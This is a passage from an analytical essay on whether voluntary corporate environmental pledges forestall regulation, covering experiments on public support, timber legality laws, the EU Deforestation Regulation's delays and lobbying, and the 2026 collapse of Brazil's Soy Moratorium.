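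In the model, a boycott hurries a regulator who, by assumption, doesn't care about boycotts. The basis for this is the group's willingness to pay for a boycott, which doesn't really explain the effect. Some of the model's other predictions are hard to believe, such as that a law is more likely to be the eventual outcome when it is expensive to run. If running the law in the example cost $5 million a year instead of $2 million, the average wait would double to 6.7 years and the chance that it ended in a law would rise from one in three to two in three. The table of who gains is more useful than these exact rates because it depends mainly on what would happen if promises were impossible.

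For a campaigner, an "active regulator" has to mean one that could pass a rule soon. A deadlocked legislature is closer to the top row of the table, even if most of its members say they want a law. Egorov and Harstad point out that their model is consistent with the United States having more activism and voluntary regulation and Europe having more public regulation. Many other differences between the two could also explain this.

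### Experiments on support for regulation

In the models, people calculate what a law is worth to them. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how people actually react to promises. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. Audubon, an American bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists.

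In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) report experiments on six environmental issues. They first asked people whether they supported strict regulations, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Then they described something companies might do voluntarily and asked again. They varied how much the companies would do and how many would take part. For packaging, the containers would have 30% or 70% recycled content, and half or all of the companies would join.

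Fairly modest promises reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company joined. To estimate what this might mean politically, the researchers simulated contests over regulation. Malhotra (2019) gives the results in a plain-language summary:

| What companies promise | How often supporters of regulation dominate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| All companies take weak steps | 16% |
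| All companies take strong steps | 4% |

When only some companies took part, support for a ban seems to have fallen only slightly, even if their promises were strong. Companies can therefore do less for the environment and get a much bigger political benefit if they all make a weaker promise. Suppose half of a set of equal-sized companies promise to use 70% recycled plastic and the rest use none, for an average of 35%. If all of them promise 30% instead, the average is lower, but support for a ban falls far more.

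Malhotra suggests that people see an industry-wide promise as a true substitute for a law. If half the industry refuses to join, the government still has an obvious job to do. Companies that want to avoid a law therefore have good reason to recruit every competitor to a weak promise. Maxwell's model also predicts that they would try to do this if they could coordinate.

These experiments may exaggerate the effect. Asking people the same question again right after telling them about a promise hints that they should reconsider. The respondents also didn't have to wonder whether companies would keep the promise, as they would after reading about Home Depot's doors. In real life, campaigners would be telling them that the promise was inadequate.

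Two studies by Dana and Nadler suggest, by contrast, that an announcement by companies can increase support for legislation. Such an announcement might lead people to think that companies are dealing with the problem and no law is needed, or to realise for the first time that the problem is serious enough to need one. The effect depends on a person's political orientation, so campaigners can't assume that an announcement which persuades one party's voters will also persuade the other's.

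The two sets of results may not conflict as much as they seem to, because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the promise, such as a ban on plastic packaging when companies were offering recycled plastic. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already agreed to do, giving sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs as examples. A promise might well make people more willing to impose the same rule on everyone, since it shows that companies can accept it, but less willing to go further. Confirming this explanation would take an experiment that asked the same people about both kinds of law.

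If that explanation is right, the danger depends on how far the promise falls short of the law campaigners ultimately want. A group that wins a promise to sell only cage-free eggs is well placed to ask for a law requiring them. If the group wants to end egg farming, the same promise could be an obstacle.

Companies' interests can also change, because a company that has paid to cut its emissions may want its competitors to have to do the same. Egorov and Harstad attribute this argument to work by Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant. Surveys of voters don't measure this effect, although a change in how a large company lobbies might matter more than a few points of public support.

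### Support for a law is not a law

A fall in support matters most when a law is close to passing. If a bill is 20 votes short in the Senate and loses a little more support, it fails anyway, but if it is one vote short, the same loss could keep it from passing for years. Even majority support may not be enough. In November 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters backed a proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons voted against it.

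In March 1995, shortly before the first United Nations climate conference in Berlin, German industry's trade associations made one of the best-known bargains of this sort. They declared that they would try to cut energy use or carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20% between 1987 and 2005. In return, the federal government shelved a planned ordinance on waste heat and held off on an energy tax. The promise was broad and rather weak, like the ones that worked in Malhotra's simulations. Because the target was per unit of output, total emissions could rise if factories produced more. The associations strengthened the declaration a year later and accepted outside monitoring.

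Despite the declaration, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens won the 1998 election and brought in an ecological tax on energy in April 1999, though manufacturers at first paid only a fifth of the normal rate. Industry may have gained a four-year delay and a large discount from the declaration, but both could have happened without it. The previous government was already reluctant to tax German factories while plans for a common European tax were stalled, and fear of foreign competition would have been reason enough to give manufacturers a discount.

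Wall Street may have had more success in avoiding regulation by making promises. In March 1995 six of the biggest American securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on trading in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the value of something else, such as a currency. The Wall Street Journal reported that they hoped to prevent legal restrictions. In 2000 Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation, and it didn't impose broad rules until 2010, after the financial crisis. But the industry also lobbied hard, and many officials thought derivatives needed little regulation, so the promise may not have mattered much.

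The vaping company JUUL had less success. It restricted shop sales of sweet and fruity flavours, which Malhotra describes as an attempt to prevent stronger measures such as a ban on all flavoured products. In January 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration announced it would act against most flavoured cartridges, including mint but not menthol. This fits the finding that a promise from part of an industry does little to reduce the demand for law, although teenage vaping had also become a national scandal by then.

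Brazil is a stronger counterexample because the government introduced its municipal blacklist and farm credit rule within two years of the soy traders' promise. That promise left much for the government to do, and the rise in forest clearing in late 2007 put the problem back in the news.

These cases show that a promise doesn't always prevent a law. They can't show how often it does, because campaigners don't know which laws governments would have passed without a promise. The experiments are better evidence that promises can reduce support for a law, while the cases more clearly show that a change of government or a visible failure can outweigh that effect.

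### Deciding whether to accept a promise

A campaign can at least estimate what it might be giving up. Suppose a law would prevent 100 units of harm a year and a promise would prevent 30. If the law eventually passes, it replaces the promise.

| Chance of a law without the promise | Chance of a law with it | Expected harm prevented without the promise | Expected harm prevented with it | Better choice |
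|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20 | 37 | Accept |
| 60% | 50% | 60 | 65 | Accept |
| 60% | 20% | 60 | 44 | Refuse |

In the bottom row, for example, the promise gives 30 units for certain and a 20% chance of another 70. When a law has a 60% chance without the promise, accepting the promise is worthwhile only if that chance stays above about 43% afterward. When the chance starts at 20%, the promise is the better choice even if it removes any chance of a law. Nobody will know these probabilities precisely, but a group that thinks a law is likely should demand much more from companies than one facing a blocked legislature. These figures also assume that companies keep the promise, and if they probably won't, the 30 should be lower.

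The group can also try to keep the chance of a law from falling, for example by putting a time limit on the promise. In Egorov and Harstad's model, a voluntary change ends the contest for good, which is why it is so useful to a company trying to avoid a law. A promise that expires after three years, or that the group will publicly review then, gives lawmakers a date to work towards. The group has to keep enough staff and members to campaign again when that date comes. Otherwise the company knows that its opponents would have to organise from scratch, and it can offer them less.

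Governments can set deadlines too. The delay in the model arises because the regulator can't commit in advance to acting. If it could credibly say that a law would take effect on a certain date unless the whole industry had changed by then, companies would have a reason to change in time instead of gambling on further delay. While campaigners are negotiating with an industry, they should ask ministers for such a date.

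Every settlement should also include a public call for law from the company. The company could sign a statement supporting a particular bill and agree not to oppose it through its trade association. General support for "sensible regulation" isn't worth much, because a company can offer it and still lobby against every actual proposal. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements when they explain a bill to the public. Some companies will refuse, or will want the group to weaken its other demands in exchange, and the group then has to decide how much the endorsement is worth. Endorsements should be easiest to get from a company that has already paid to change and whose competitors have not.

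If a group withheld praise for partial steps, companies would find it harder to use a promise as evidence that the problem is solved. But in Baron and Diermeier's model, praise is one of the rewards that make companies concede. A group that never praises companies will miss some promises it could have won, such as one from the invented furniture chain with thin margins.

A sensible compromise is to praise exactly what the company did and say in the same statement what a law still needs to do. "This retailer has stopped buying mahogany from this forest, and its competitors should have to do the same" gives the company some credit without implying that the industry can regulate itself. Groups should be most careful when a trade association announces that every member has joined a scheme, because this kind of promise is the most likely to reduce support for a law. Before endorsing the scheme,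 they should work out how many members would have to change anything to comply.

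## Turning private rules into law

The 2016 law on the Great Bear Rainforest grew out of a deal between loggers and campaigners, but legislatures rarely adopt a private rule in full. Governments more often adopt part of one, and a label is the easiest part to adopt.

### Governments as customers and landlords

Governments buy wood for building and paper for offices, so they can insist on certified wood without passing a law, as a retailer can. When British officials assessed the main labels in 2004, they accepted FSC as proof that timber was sustainable, but PEFC and the American industry's SFI only as proof that it was legal. PEFC and SFI tightened their rules, and the next year the officials accepted them as proof of sustainability too.

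A government that owns forests can go further and require certification from those who log them. In the 1990s Guatemala began granting 25-year logging concessions in the Maya Biosphere Reserve, mostly to local communities, on condition that they obtained FSC certification within three years. A concession holder that lost its certificate could lose its concession as well as customers. The active concessions have lost much less forest than other parts of the reserve. But a community with a long-term right to sell timber has reason to keep ranchers out even without certification, so certification doesn't explain all of the difference.

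Bolivia, which struggled to enforce its own regulations, passed a forestry law in 1996 that accepted a certificate in place of a government audit. This saved officials work, but it made them depend on an auditor chosen and paid by the logging company.

### Why American loggers backed a timber law

The United States took a different approach in May 2008, when Congress extended the Lacey Act to most plants and plant products. The amendment made it illegal to import or sell wood cut in breach of the laws of the country where it grew, and it required importers to declare the species and the country of harvest. Penalties depend partly on whether a company took "due care", so an importer can't escape them just by not asking questions.

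The American Forest & Paper Association, which had launched SFI as a rival to FSC, supported the amendment alongside environmental groups and the steelworkers' union. A study it commissioned in 2004 had estimated that illegal wood cost American exporters about $460 million a year by depressing prices. Most of its members' wood was already legal, so the law would mainly burden importers and foreign competitors.

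Campaigners' investigations then helped to enforce the law. In 2013 EIA published its findings on Lumber Liquidators, an American chain whose Chinese-made flooring contained oak from illegal logging in the Russian Far East. The company pleaded guilty in 2015 and agreed to pay more than $13 million. But if EIA is right about Home Depot's doors, Americans kept buying illegal okoume for years afterwards.

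The European Union passed a similar law, the EU Timber Regulation, in 2010, and it took effect in March 2013. It banned the sale of illegally cut timber and required whoever first sold the wood in the EU to find out where it came from, assess the risk that it was illegal and reduce that risk. Member states were responsible for enforcing the law, and some did little. In Britain's first prosecution, in 2017, a court fined a furniture retailer £5,000 over a sideboard from India.

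### Legal timber or sustainable timber

Unlike Austria's short-lived import restrictions, both laws enforced the producing country's own rules, so Malaysia could hardly complain that anyone was dictating to it.

The drawback is that a lot of destructive logging is legal. In most of the Cerrado, for example, a landowner may clear up to 80% of a property. With the right permits, wood from that clearing passes a legality test. A government can also make more wood legal by weakening its laws.

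*Transnational governance and the re‐centered state* (Bartley 2014) describes this as a change of direction after two decades of voluntary private standards. Governments were regulating again, but on the narrower question of whether the wood was legal, rather than whether the forest was well managed. Other scholars expected the new laws to strengthen certification, since an importer could use a certificate as evidence of legality. Bartley was less confident, because an importer who only wants to stay out of court may prefer a cheap legality check to an FSC audit.

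Benjamin Cashore and Michael Stone were more hopeful in *Can legality verification rescue global forest governance?* (2012). They thought a modest standard could win over producers and governments that had rejected FSC, the much stricter standard campaigners had started with in the 1990s. They expected the modest standard to be easier to raise once most of the trade was tracking its wood and illegal loggers could no longer undercut everyone else.

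The two sides were closer than that suggests. *Re-centering the State*, a chapter from Bartley's later book on private rules for forests and factories, argues that the timber legality laws could overcome some of the limits of private standards. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether these laws would lead to stricter ones. In Europe they did, although the stricter law had not yet taken effect in early December 2026.

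### What the EU Deforestation Regulation requires

In 2014 dozens of governments and many large companies endorsed the New York Declaration on Forests, which called on business to stop deforestation for palm oil, soy, paper and beef by 2020. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law by 377 votes to 75, with 243 abstentions, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updates on the EU Regulation on Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)*. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the EU Deforestation Regulation, describes the declaration's aim as "a goal that was not achieved". Although promises can weaken support for regulation in experiments, the failure to keep this one became an argument for regulation.

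The regulation replaces the timber law and covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, along with many products made from them. Goods must meet three conditions:

- They come from land that nobody has deforested since 31 December 2020.
- Their production was legal in the country of origin, including under its land, labour and tax laws.
- A company has filed a due diligence statement for them, taking responsibility for the first two conditions.

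A company importing soy from Brazil, for example, must first collect the coordinates of every plot where the soy grew, including a full outline of any plot larger than four hectares. It must then assess the risk that the soy breaks the rules, considering factors such as local deforestation, corruption and the chance that somebody mixed in other soy. If the risk is more than negligible, the company must reduce it, for instance by commissioning an audit, before selling the soy. If any part of a plot fails the deforestation test, the company cannot sell any of the soy grown on that plot.

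For cattle, the importer needs the location of every place where the animals were kept. This addresses a weakness in the meatpackers' pledges, under which companies for years checked only the last ranch. A rancher can still lie about where a calf was born, but the law requires the importer to ask.

The law has gaps too. It applies to individual plots rather than whole properties, so a farmer who clears a new field may still be able to sell soy from an old one. It protects only land it defines as forest, which leaves out much of the Cerrado. For wood, it also bans *forest degradation*, but defines this as turning natural forest into plantations, other planted forest or sparser woodland. A company can cut down old growth and let the forest grow back naturally without breaching that rule, so the law would not have given the Clayoquot Sound protesters what they wanted.

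The EU causes only a small share of global deforestation, which also limits the law's possible effect. By the preamble's estimate, EU consumption and production of six of the commodities would cause about 248,000 hectares of deforestation a year by 2030 without a law. The world loses about 10 million hectares of forest a year, so even perfect compliance would directly address only about 2.5% of that.

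### Why a label is not proof

A company can use certification in its risk assessment, but only as "complementary information", in the words of the European Union text. The company still has to collect the coordinates and is responsible for the result. A certificate may show that a forest passed its last audit without showing where a particular shipment came from. For paper with an FSC Mix label, the importer would need to trace the uncertified fibre too.

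If a label were enough, an importer could also blame a bad shipment on an auditor the producer had paid. The regulation does accept one kind of certificate as proof of legality, the timber licences that some governments issue under agreements with the EU, but even those don't prove that the wood is deforestation-free.

### How likely a cheat is to be caught

Every year, each member state must check at least 9% of the companies trading goods from high-risk countries, 3% for standard-risk countries and 1% for low-risk ones. The European Commission has classed Brazil and Indonesia as standard risk. The maximum fine must be at least 4% of a company's annual turnover in the EU, and authorities can also confiscate the goods and the revenue from them.

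A hypothetical importer with €200 million of EU sales could therefore face a fine of €8 million. If it has a 3% chance of being checked each year, and every check uncovers the cheating and leads to the full fine, the expected fine is €240,000 a year. If clean soy costs the company an extra €1 million a year, it would save money by cheating, unless expected losses from confiscation or bad publicity made up the difference.

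Campaigners can change that calculation. Anyone may send the authorities a *substantiated concern*, a complaint backed by verifiable evidence, and officials must assess it and take any steps needed, including checks. If investigators' evidence raised the chance of a check to 50%, the expected fine would be €4 million, and complying would be cheaper. The skills EIA used to embarrass Home Depot could be more useful under this law.

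### Two delays and a lighter law

| Date | What changed | Start for large companies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Regulation enters into force | 30 December 2024 |
| December 2024 | First delay | 30 December 2025 |
| December 2025 | Second delay and simplification | 30 December 2026 |
| May 2026 | Commission review | Unchanged |
| September 2026 | New product list | Unchanged, but a year later for newly added products |

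The Commission said it was planning the second delay because it expected far more filings than its computer system could handle, according to InfluenceMap's *Repeated Delays Hinder EU Deforestation Regulation*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), reduced the number of filings by ending most checks further down the supply chain. The company that first puts the goods on the EU market still does due diligence, but a manufacturer or supermarket that buys from it no longer has to confirm that this was done. Large buyers have to verify the due diligence only if they receive a substantiated concern. Small producers in low-risk countries can file a single declaration and give a postal address instead of coordinates.

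Hugo Schally, who originally drafted the regulation at the Commission, thought that dropping the downstream checks had "hollowed out" the law, according to e-mc2.gr's *EU legislation intended to fight deforestation has been effectively ‘dismantled’*, which republished a Guardian article. The change moved most of the work to importers, many of which are hard for campaigners to embarrass because, unlike supermarkets and chocolate makers, they have no brands to protect. In principle, though, one honest check at the border is enough, and repeating it at every later sale adds paperwork.

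The May 2026 review kept the start date. 3BL Media's *EUDR 2026*, an article by a certification company that stands to gain from the law, put the fall in compliance costs at 75%. dpa-AFX's *EU-Kommission nimmt Leder aus Regeln zum Waldschutz aus* (2026) reports that the Commission exempted leather and cattle hides in July. The law would therefore ban beef from a newly cleared ranch but not the hide of the same animal. But the September list also added instant coffee and some palm oil products from December 2027, according to tv3.lt's *Pirkėjams*.

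On 2 December 2026, the law firm Matheson still expected the EU Deforestation Regulation to apply from 30 December, and from 30 June 2027 for most small businesses. Ireland's penalties, including fines of up to €10 million or 4% of EU turnover, were still only in a draft bill (Matheson, *EU Deforestation Regulation*, 2026). The regulation would apply in Ireland even without the bill, but officials might have to start enforcing it without all the powers they needed to punish violations.

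### Who lobbied

The campaign group Mighty Earth counted more than 350 meetings about the law that 24 American companies and trade bodies held with EU politicians and senior officials between July 2024 and July 2026. The 24 included the National Alliance of Forest Owners, the US Soybean Export Council and the grain traders Cargill and Bunge, according to UA.News' *Mighty Earth reports more than 350 US lobbyist meetings on EUDR*. Mighty Earth presents the meetings as a campaign to delay and weaken the law. The industry groups and companies that replied denied coordinating to derail it. The soybean council said it wanted a transition period, and Bunge said it supported the law's goals. The number of meetings doesn't show what anyone asked for in them.

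The US government sought a new "zero-risk" category for its exporters, according to Mighty Earth's statement in BusinessGhana's *EU urged not to bow to US meddling on forest law*. Mighty Earth also reports that 32 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the European Commission to oppose the category and any further delay. In Austria, trade associations warned of bureaucracy and higher prices. They face a real difficulty, according to Heute's *Bereits Ende Dezember neuer Preis-Hammer im Supermarkt*, because millions of small farmers grow cocoa and coffee, and traders often mix their crops in large silos.

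Some large food companies, including Nestlé and Ferrero, opposed the second delay in 2025. They had already spent money on tracing their ingredients, and each postponement let competitors that had done nothing avoid the same expense. Global Canopy's *Data points to EU forest law spurring action on key supply chains* (2026) found that the number of companies reporting they could trace their supplies had risen for eight of nine commodities. Only 45 of the 500 companies it assessed (9%) named the coming law as a reason, though others may have acted because of it without saying so.

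### Which promises became law

Timber laws passed when producers in the importing country expected to gain from them. American forestry companies supported the Lacey amendment because it penalised foreign competitors for breaking laws that the American companies mostly obeyed. Under the EU regulation, American forest owners had to supply new information about their own land, and their trade body lobbied against it. This history only partly supports Cashore and Stone. Europe did raise its standard after starting with legality, but some of the groups that had supported the lower standard did not support the higher one.

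Home Depot's promise on old growth never had such allies, because a law against selling old-growth wood would have hurt North American loggers and helped few domestic companies. Brazil's soy moratorium ruled out forest clearing that Brazilian law allowed, so turning it into law would have taken a right away from landowners. For mackerel, several governments would have had to agree to the same rule, whereas the EU can stop a shipment at its own border.

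A rule is also easier to turn into law if somebody has already shown that it can work. The soy traders had been checking farms against satellite maps and a cutoff date for well over a decade before the EU required something similar. This made it harder for companies to argue that tracing soy to a field was impossible. It doesn't prove that the traders' pledge caused the law, because the EU already had a timber regulation to build on and a Parliament that wanted to go further.

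A campaign that wants its promise to become law should therefore ask for data that a regulator could use, such as plot coordinates rather than a list of approved suppliers. It should also recruit companies that have already paid to comply, so that they lobby for the law before it passes and against any proposal to delay it.

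## Keeping rules in force when politics changes

Laws and company promises both have to survive later governments. Both have failed in the Brazilian Amazon since 2012. Federal enforcement weakened over several years and then recovered, while the companies' Soy Moratorium held for almost two decades and collapsed at the start of 2026.

### How enforcement weakened and recovered

The area cleared each year reached a low in 2012, then rose unevenly until 2021. The latest figure, from INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026), is the lowest since records began in 1988.

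| Year to July | Whole Amazon (km²) | Mato Grosso (km²) | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4,571 | 757 | New Forest Code |
| 2021 | 13,038 | 2,213 | |
| 2022 | 11,594 | 1,927 | |
| 2023 | 9,064 | 2,048 | Lula returns as president (January) |
| 2024 | 6,518 | 1,257 | |
| 2025 | 5,796 | 1,572 | |
| 2026 | 3,335 | 849 | Traders leave the Soy Moratorium (January) |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 are first estimates.

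Enforcement was already weakening before Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019. The Forest Code of 2012 gave landowners an "amnesty" for 43 years of violations of the previous code, according to *Deforestation and Carbon Loss in Southwest Amazonia*. A constitutional amendment froze federal spending in 2016, and the government cut the Environment Ministry's budget by 43%. Presidential decrees in 2017 and 2019 then let people who had illegally seized land between 2005 and 2014 get legal title to it, according to *Business-as-usual trends will largely miss 2030 global conservation targets*. Each amnesty gave people reason to expect that later violations would be forgiven too.

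Bolsonaro went much further. His government ended the 2004 federal action plan, according to Superinteressante's *Desmatamento na Amazônia e no Cerrado cai para o menor nível* (2026). *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement* reports that in 2019 and 2020 embargoes on illegally cleared land fell by 59% and confiscations by 55%, although spending on enforcement rose. It also examines a 2019 change that centralised cases and added "conciliation hearings", where offenders could settle. The share of cases that ended in a paid fine dropped from 17% to 5%. If the same odds applied to every fine, the average amount a landowner could expect to pay on a R$1 million fine fell from R$170,000 to R$50,000.

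*Deter 2025/2026* (Almeida, 2026) gives figures for the Amazon biome, a slightly different area. Clearing there rose from 6,958 km² in the year to July 2018 to 10,701 km² the next year. Bolsonaro became president five months into that second year, so he may not be responsible for the whole increase.

The legal limits on clearing stayed in place throughout, and INPE kept monitoring the forest, so Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government had a base to rebuild from when it took over in 2023. It restored the action plan, hired staff for the enforcement agencies and cut off farm credit to people who cleared illegally. Over four years Ibama issued R$11.8 billion in fines and embargoed more than 18,000 km², according to the Environment Ministry's figures in Sampi's *Amazônia e cerrado têm menor desmatamento já registrado* (2026). Annual clearing fell by 71% between 2022 and 2026. A slump in farming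 is unlikely to explain the fall, because farm output is on course to be worth almost 18% more in 2026 than in 2022.

The recovery could easily have ended in 2026. Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026) reports that Lula won re-election on 25 October by 51.79% to 48.21% over Bolsonaro's son Flávio, who refused to accept the result. Voters also chose a conservative Congress, where a bill to limit the use of satellite images in enforcement had been advancing. If the bill passes, Ibama could lose the images that let its officers reach clearings in time, whoever is president.

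The soy traders kept their promise while Bolsonaro was in office. Rausch and colleagues write that private commitments can be a "backstop" when public enforcement declines, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Mato Grosso, the main soy state, clearing nearly tripled between 2012 and 2021, about the same increase as in the Amazon as a whole. However, TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja* cites INPE data showing that clearing fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities monitored under the moratorium, while it rose by 55% across the Amazon. The pledge may have protected those municipalities, or they may have had little forest left, but it didn't stop the increase elsewhere.

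### How the soy pact ended

The moratorium was temporary at first, and its members renewed it for short periods until 2016, when they extended it indefinitely. It collapsed after a state government made it expensive to keep.

In 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law withdrawing tax incentives from companies that join agreements that restrict farm expansion more than Brazilian law does. Rondônia passed a similar law. Neither state banned the moratorium. Supreme Court justice Flávio Dino suspended the Mato Grosso law for a time, but it came into force on 1 January 2026.

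Meanwhile, soy growers and congressional committees had complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, that the traders were running a collective boycott. In August 2025 CADE's investigators opened a case against two trade associations and about 30 companies, and ordered the companies to suspend the moratorium or pay R$250,000 a day. A federal court blocked the order within days, and in November Dino paused the whole case until the Supreme Court could rule, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), an account by the law firm Lefosse.

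The moratorium had been effective because nearly all the traders followed the same rule, and that was what the complaint challenged. Rausch and colleagues found no consistent difference between prices in soy markets under the moratorium and prices nearby. This is some evidence against price-fixing, but a boycott can be anticompetitive without affecting prices.

On 5 January 2026, four days after the tax law took effect, the traders' association Abiove announced that it was leaving the moratorium. Its members include Cargill, Bunge and the Chinese company COFCO. Amaggi and Glencore, which it doesn't represent, left too. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) reports that Mato Grosso's governor called Abiove's decision a "victory". Abiove said any company could stay in on its own if it gave up the tax breaks. By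 July, the moratorium's website listed no signatories, according to Mongabay (2026).

Staying would have meant losing the tax break, which helps explain why nobody stayed. Suppose a trader earns $20 million a year on soy from Mato Grosso, including $10 million from the tax break. In Baron and Diermeier's model, it will keep its promise only if campaigners can cost it more than $10 million a year. But campaigners would have to threaten all the companies that left, and RAN, for one, planned on no more than three campaigns at a time. A trader that stayed alone would also protect very little forest, since farmers could sell to its rivals.

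The Supreme Court ruled on 12 August 2026, after talks between the two sides had failed. A majority upheld the state laws, as AP reported, and a majority also found the moratorium constitutional. Dino reasoned that a state may attach conditions to its tax breaks, and that companies remain free to set stricter buying rules if they accept losing those breaks. Only the court's president, Edson Fachin, thought the state laws unconstitutional, because they used taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment. Three other justices dissented on the moratorium. One of them, Dias Toffoli, considered the moratorium a cartel but thought CADE should decide.

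The court ordered the dismissal of every case that rested on the moratorium being illegal. CADE dropped its own case in September without deciding whether the moratorium had broken competition law, and closed it for good on 7 October. It also fined the Mato Grosso growers' association R$250,000 for an appeal meant to delay, though a federal court suspended the fine a week later. Seven months after abandoning their promise, the traders learned that it was legal. Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense, and the growers promised to fight any attempt to recreate it.

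### A forecast of extra clearing

Rausch and colleagues estimate that the end of the moratorium will lead to 1.4 million hectares of additional clearing in the Amazon over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. That is about 1,400 km² a year, with a range of roughly 700 to 2,100. They based this projection on the 2020 estimate of how much the moratorium had reduced clearing.

They expect most of the damage to happen outside soy farms, because land speculation, which the moratorium had discouraged, may pick up again. About 28.7 million hectares of soy-suitable forest are on public land that the state hasn't assigned a use, where people often clear first and claim ownership later. Soy farms have only about 60,000 hectares of forest that their owners could still legally clear, and farmers could already expand soy by 1.7 million hectares without clearing anything.

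The forecast assumes that removing the rule will undo the benefit of introducing it. Heilmayr and colleagues measured that benefit over a decade that began with more than 14,000 km² of clearing a year. If the moratorium cut clearing on soy-suitable land by 35%, ending it would raise clearing there by 54%, but that increase would cover a much smaller area at a time when little land is being cleared. Some of the extra clearing in the Amazon might also replace clearing elsewhere. If the 56% leakage rate from Villoria and colleagues' model applied in reverse, the net increase would be about 600,000 hectares. However, the forecast leaves out the growth of biofuels, and the loss could be larger if a future government stopped enforcing the law.

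The researchers are not neutral. Two of them worked on the 2020 study, so the forecast isn't an independent check of it. Another, Tiago Reis, works for WWF-Brazil. WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil both belonged to the moratorium's working group and intervened in the Supreme Court case to defend the moratorium. The researchers disclosed the two groups' roles and published their data and code, so readers can at least rerun the analysis.

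### Why one low year settles little

The growers' association told the Supreme Court that the forecasts were "alarmist", because deforestation had fallen by 38% in the first half of 2026. Abiove replied that the fall confirmed that the moratorium and public policy, working together, had produced lasting results. The figures don't support either conclusion.

The record-low year ran from August 2025 to July 2026, so its first five months came before the traders left. Forest is easiest to clear in the dry season, mainly July to September, and the only one of those months that fell within the record-low year and after the exit was July 2026. Anyone who cleared forest for soy that month could not harvest a crop there until 2027. A speculator could not know until August whether the Supreme Court would save the moratorium, or until late October who would run Ibama.

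The predicted effect is also smaller than the ordinary year-to-year change in clearing, which fell by about 2,400 km² in the latest year. The 3,335 km² that INPE reported could mean that the traders' exit had no effect, or that better enforcement would have brought clearing down to 1,935 km² and the exit added 1,400 km².

A single year's change in forest clearing can be misleading, as Mato Grosso shows. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025) reports that it was the only state where clearing rose in the year to July 2025, by 25%. The moratorium was still in force then. Clearing there fell by almost half the next year, when the traders left, but this doesn't show that the moratorium had been causing deforestation.

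Satellite alerts for deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon covered 350 km² in September 2026, 9% more than a year earlier, though the total for the first nine months was still down 26.9%, according to ABC Color's *La deforestación en la Amazonía brasileña sube un 9 % en septiembre* (2026). Mongabay reports that forecasters expected a strong El Niño to bring drought to parts of the Amazon until early 2027, which would make fires more likely. Campaigners should therefore be slow to blame the traders if clearing rises in 2027. A fair test would repeat Heilmayr and colleagues' comparison with several years of new data.

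### What makes a rule last

A new president could revive federal enforcement because the law, the satellites and the agency were still there. Nobody can revive the moratorium that way, because most of the traders would have to return together and each would lose its tax breaks by returning. The moratorium had survived Bolsonaro's presidency because he couldn't end it by neglect. But any trader could leave just by announcing its withdrawal, while landowners can't opt out of the Forest Code.

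Landowners who break the law can wait for an amnesty, though, and the moratorium was stricter on this point. Someone who violates the Forest Code can later correct the violation, but the moratorium permanently barred its traders from buying from land cleared after July 2008. Rausch and colleagues oppose moving that date to 2020 to match the EU Deforestation Regulation, because farmers would then expect it to move again.

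Before settling for a promise, a campaign should work out how much a hostile government could raise the cost of keeping it. Keeping the moratorium cost traders little until Mato Grosso passed a law withholding tax breaks from companies with stricter buying policies. Campaigners could have asked for federal protection while the government was friendly, including a rule against such penalties. Brazil's Supreme Court has now protected agreements like the moratorium from claims that they are illegal, but not from the loss of tax breaks. The states have also faced some pressure from abroad. In June 2026 the US trade representative cited Mato Grosso's law in a decision that became the legal basis for a 25% tariff against Brazil.

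Abiove said its members would still check for deforestation because European customers require it. But Reis told Superinteressante (*Fim de “moratória da soja” ameaça a Amazônia*, 2026) that the European Union takes only 15% of Brazil's soy, and he expects the rest to go unchecked to Asian and Brazilian buyers. A campaign to restore the old rule would need support from Chinese importers as well as European supermarkets.

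The government could make that easier by publishing a list of properties with no clearing since 2008, which a 2023 decree allows the Environment Ministry to do. Each trader could consult the list without an agreement with its competitors, which should reduce the antitrust risk, though a state might still withdraw the trader's tax breaks. Federal prosecutors run another scheme, the Green Grains Protocol, but it targets only illegal clearing, covers only Pará so far, and relies on auditors hired by the traders to check a sample of purchases. The ministry's list would be a stronger replacement, as long as the next president kept publishing it.

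## Answering the charge that nobody elected the campaigners

Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon clear a fifth of their property. The soy moratorium set a stricter rule, which traders and campaign groups agreed on among themselves. Brazil's soy growers objected that they could vote for the Congress that wrote the law but had no vote on the moratorium. This objection would stand however much forest the moratorium saved.

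Dias Toffoli, one of the Supreme Court justices who dissented on the soy moratorium, complained in August 2026 that a producer who can legally grow soy on a piece of land "cannot sell the soy", according to TNOnline. He thought this hurt small and medium farmers but not large ones. In a March vote, reported in *No STF, Toffoli vota contra suspensão de processos sobre moratória da soja* (2026), he had also written that the moratorium affected the "democratic management" of land.

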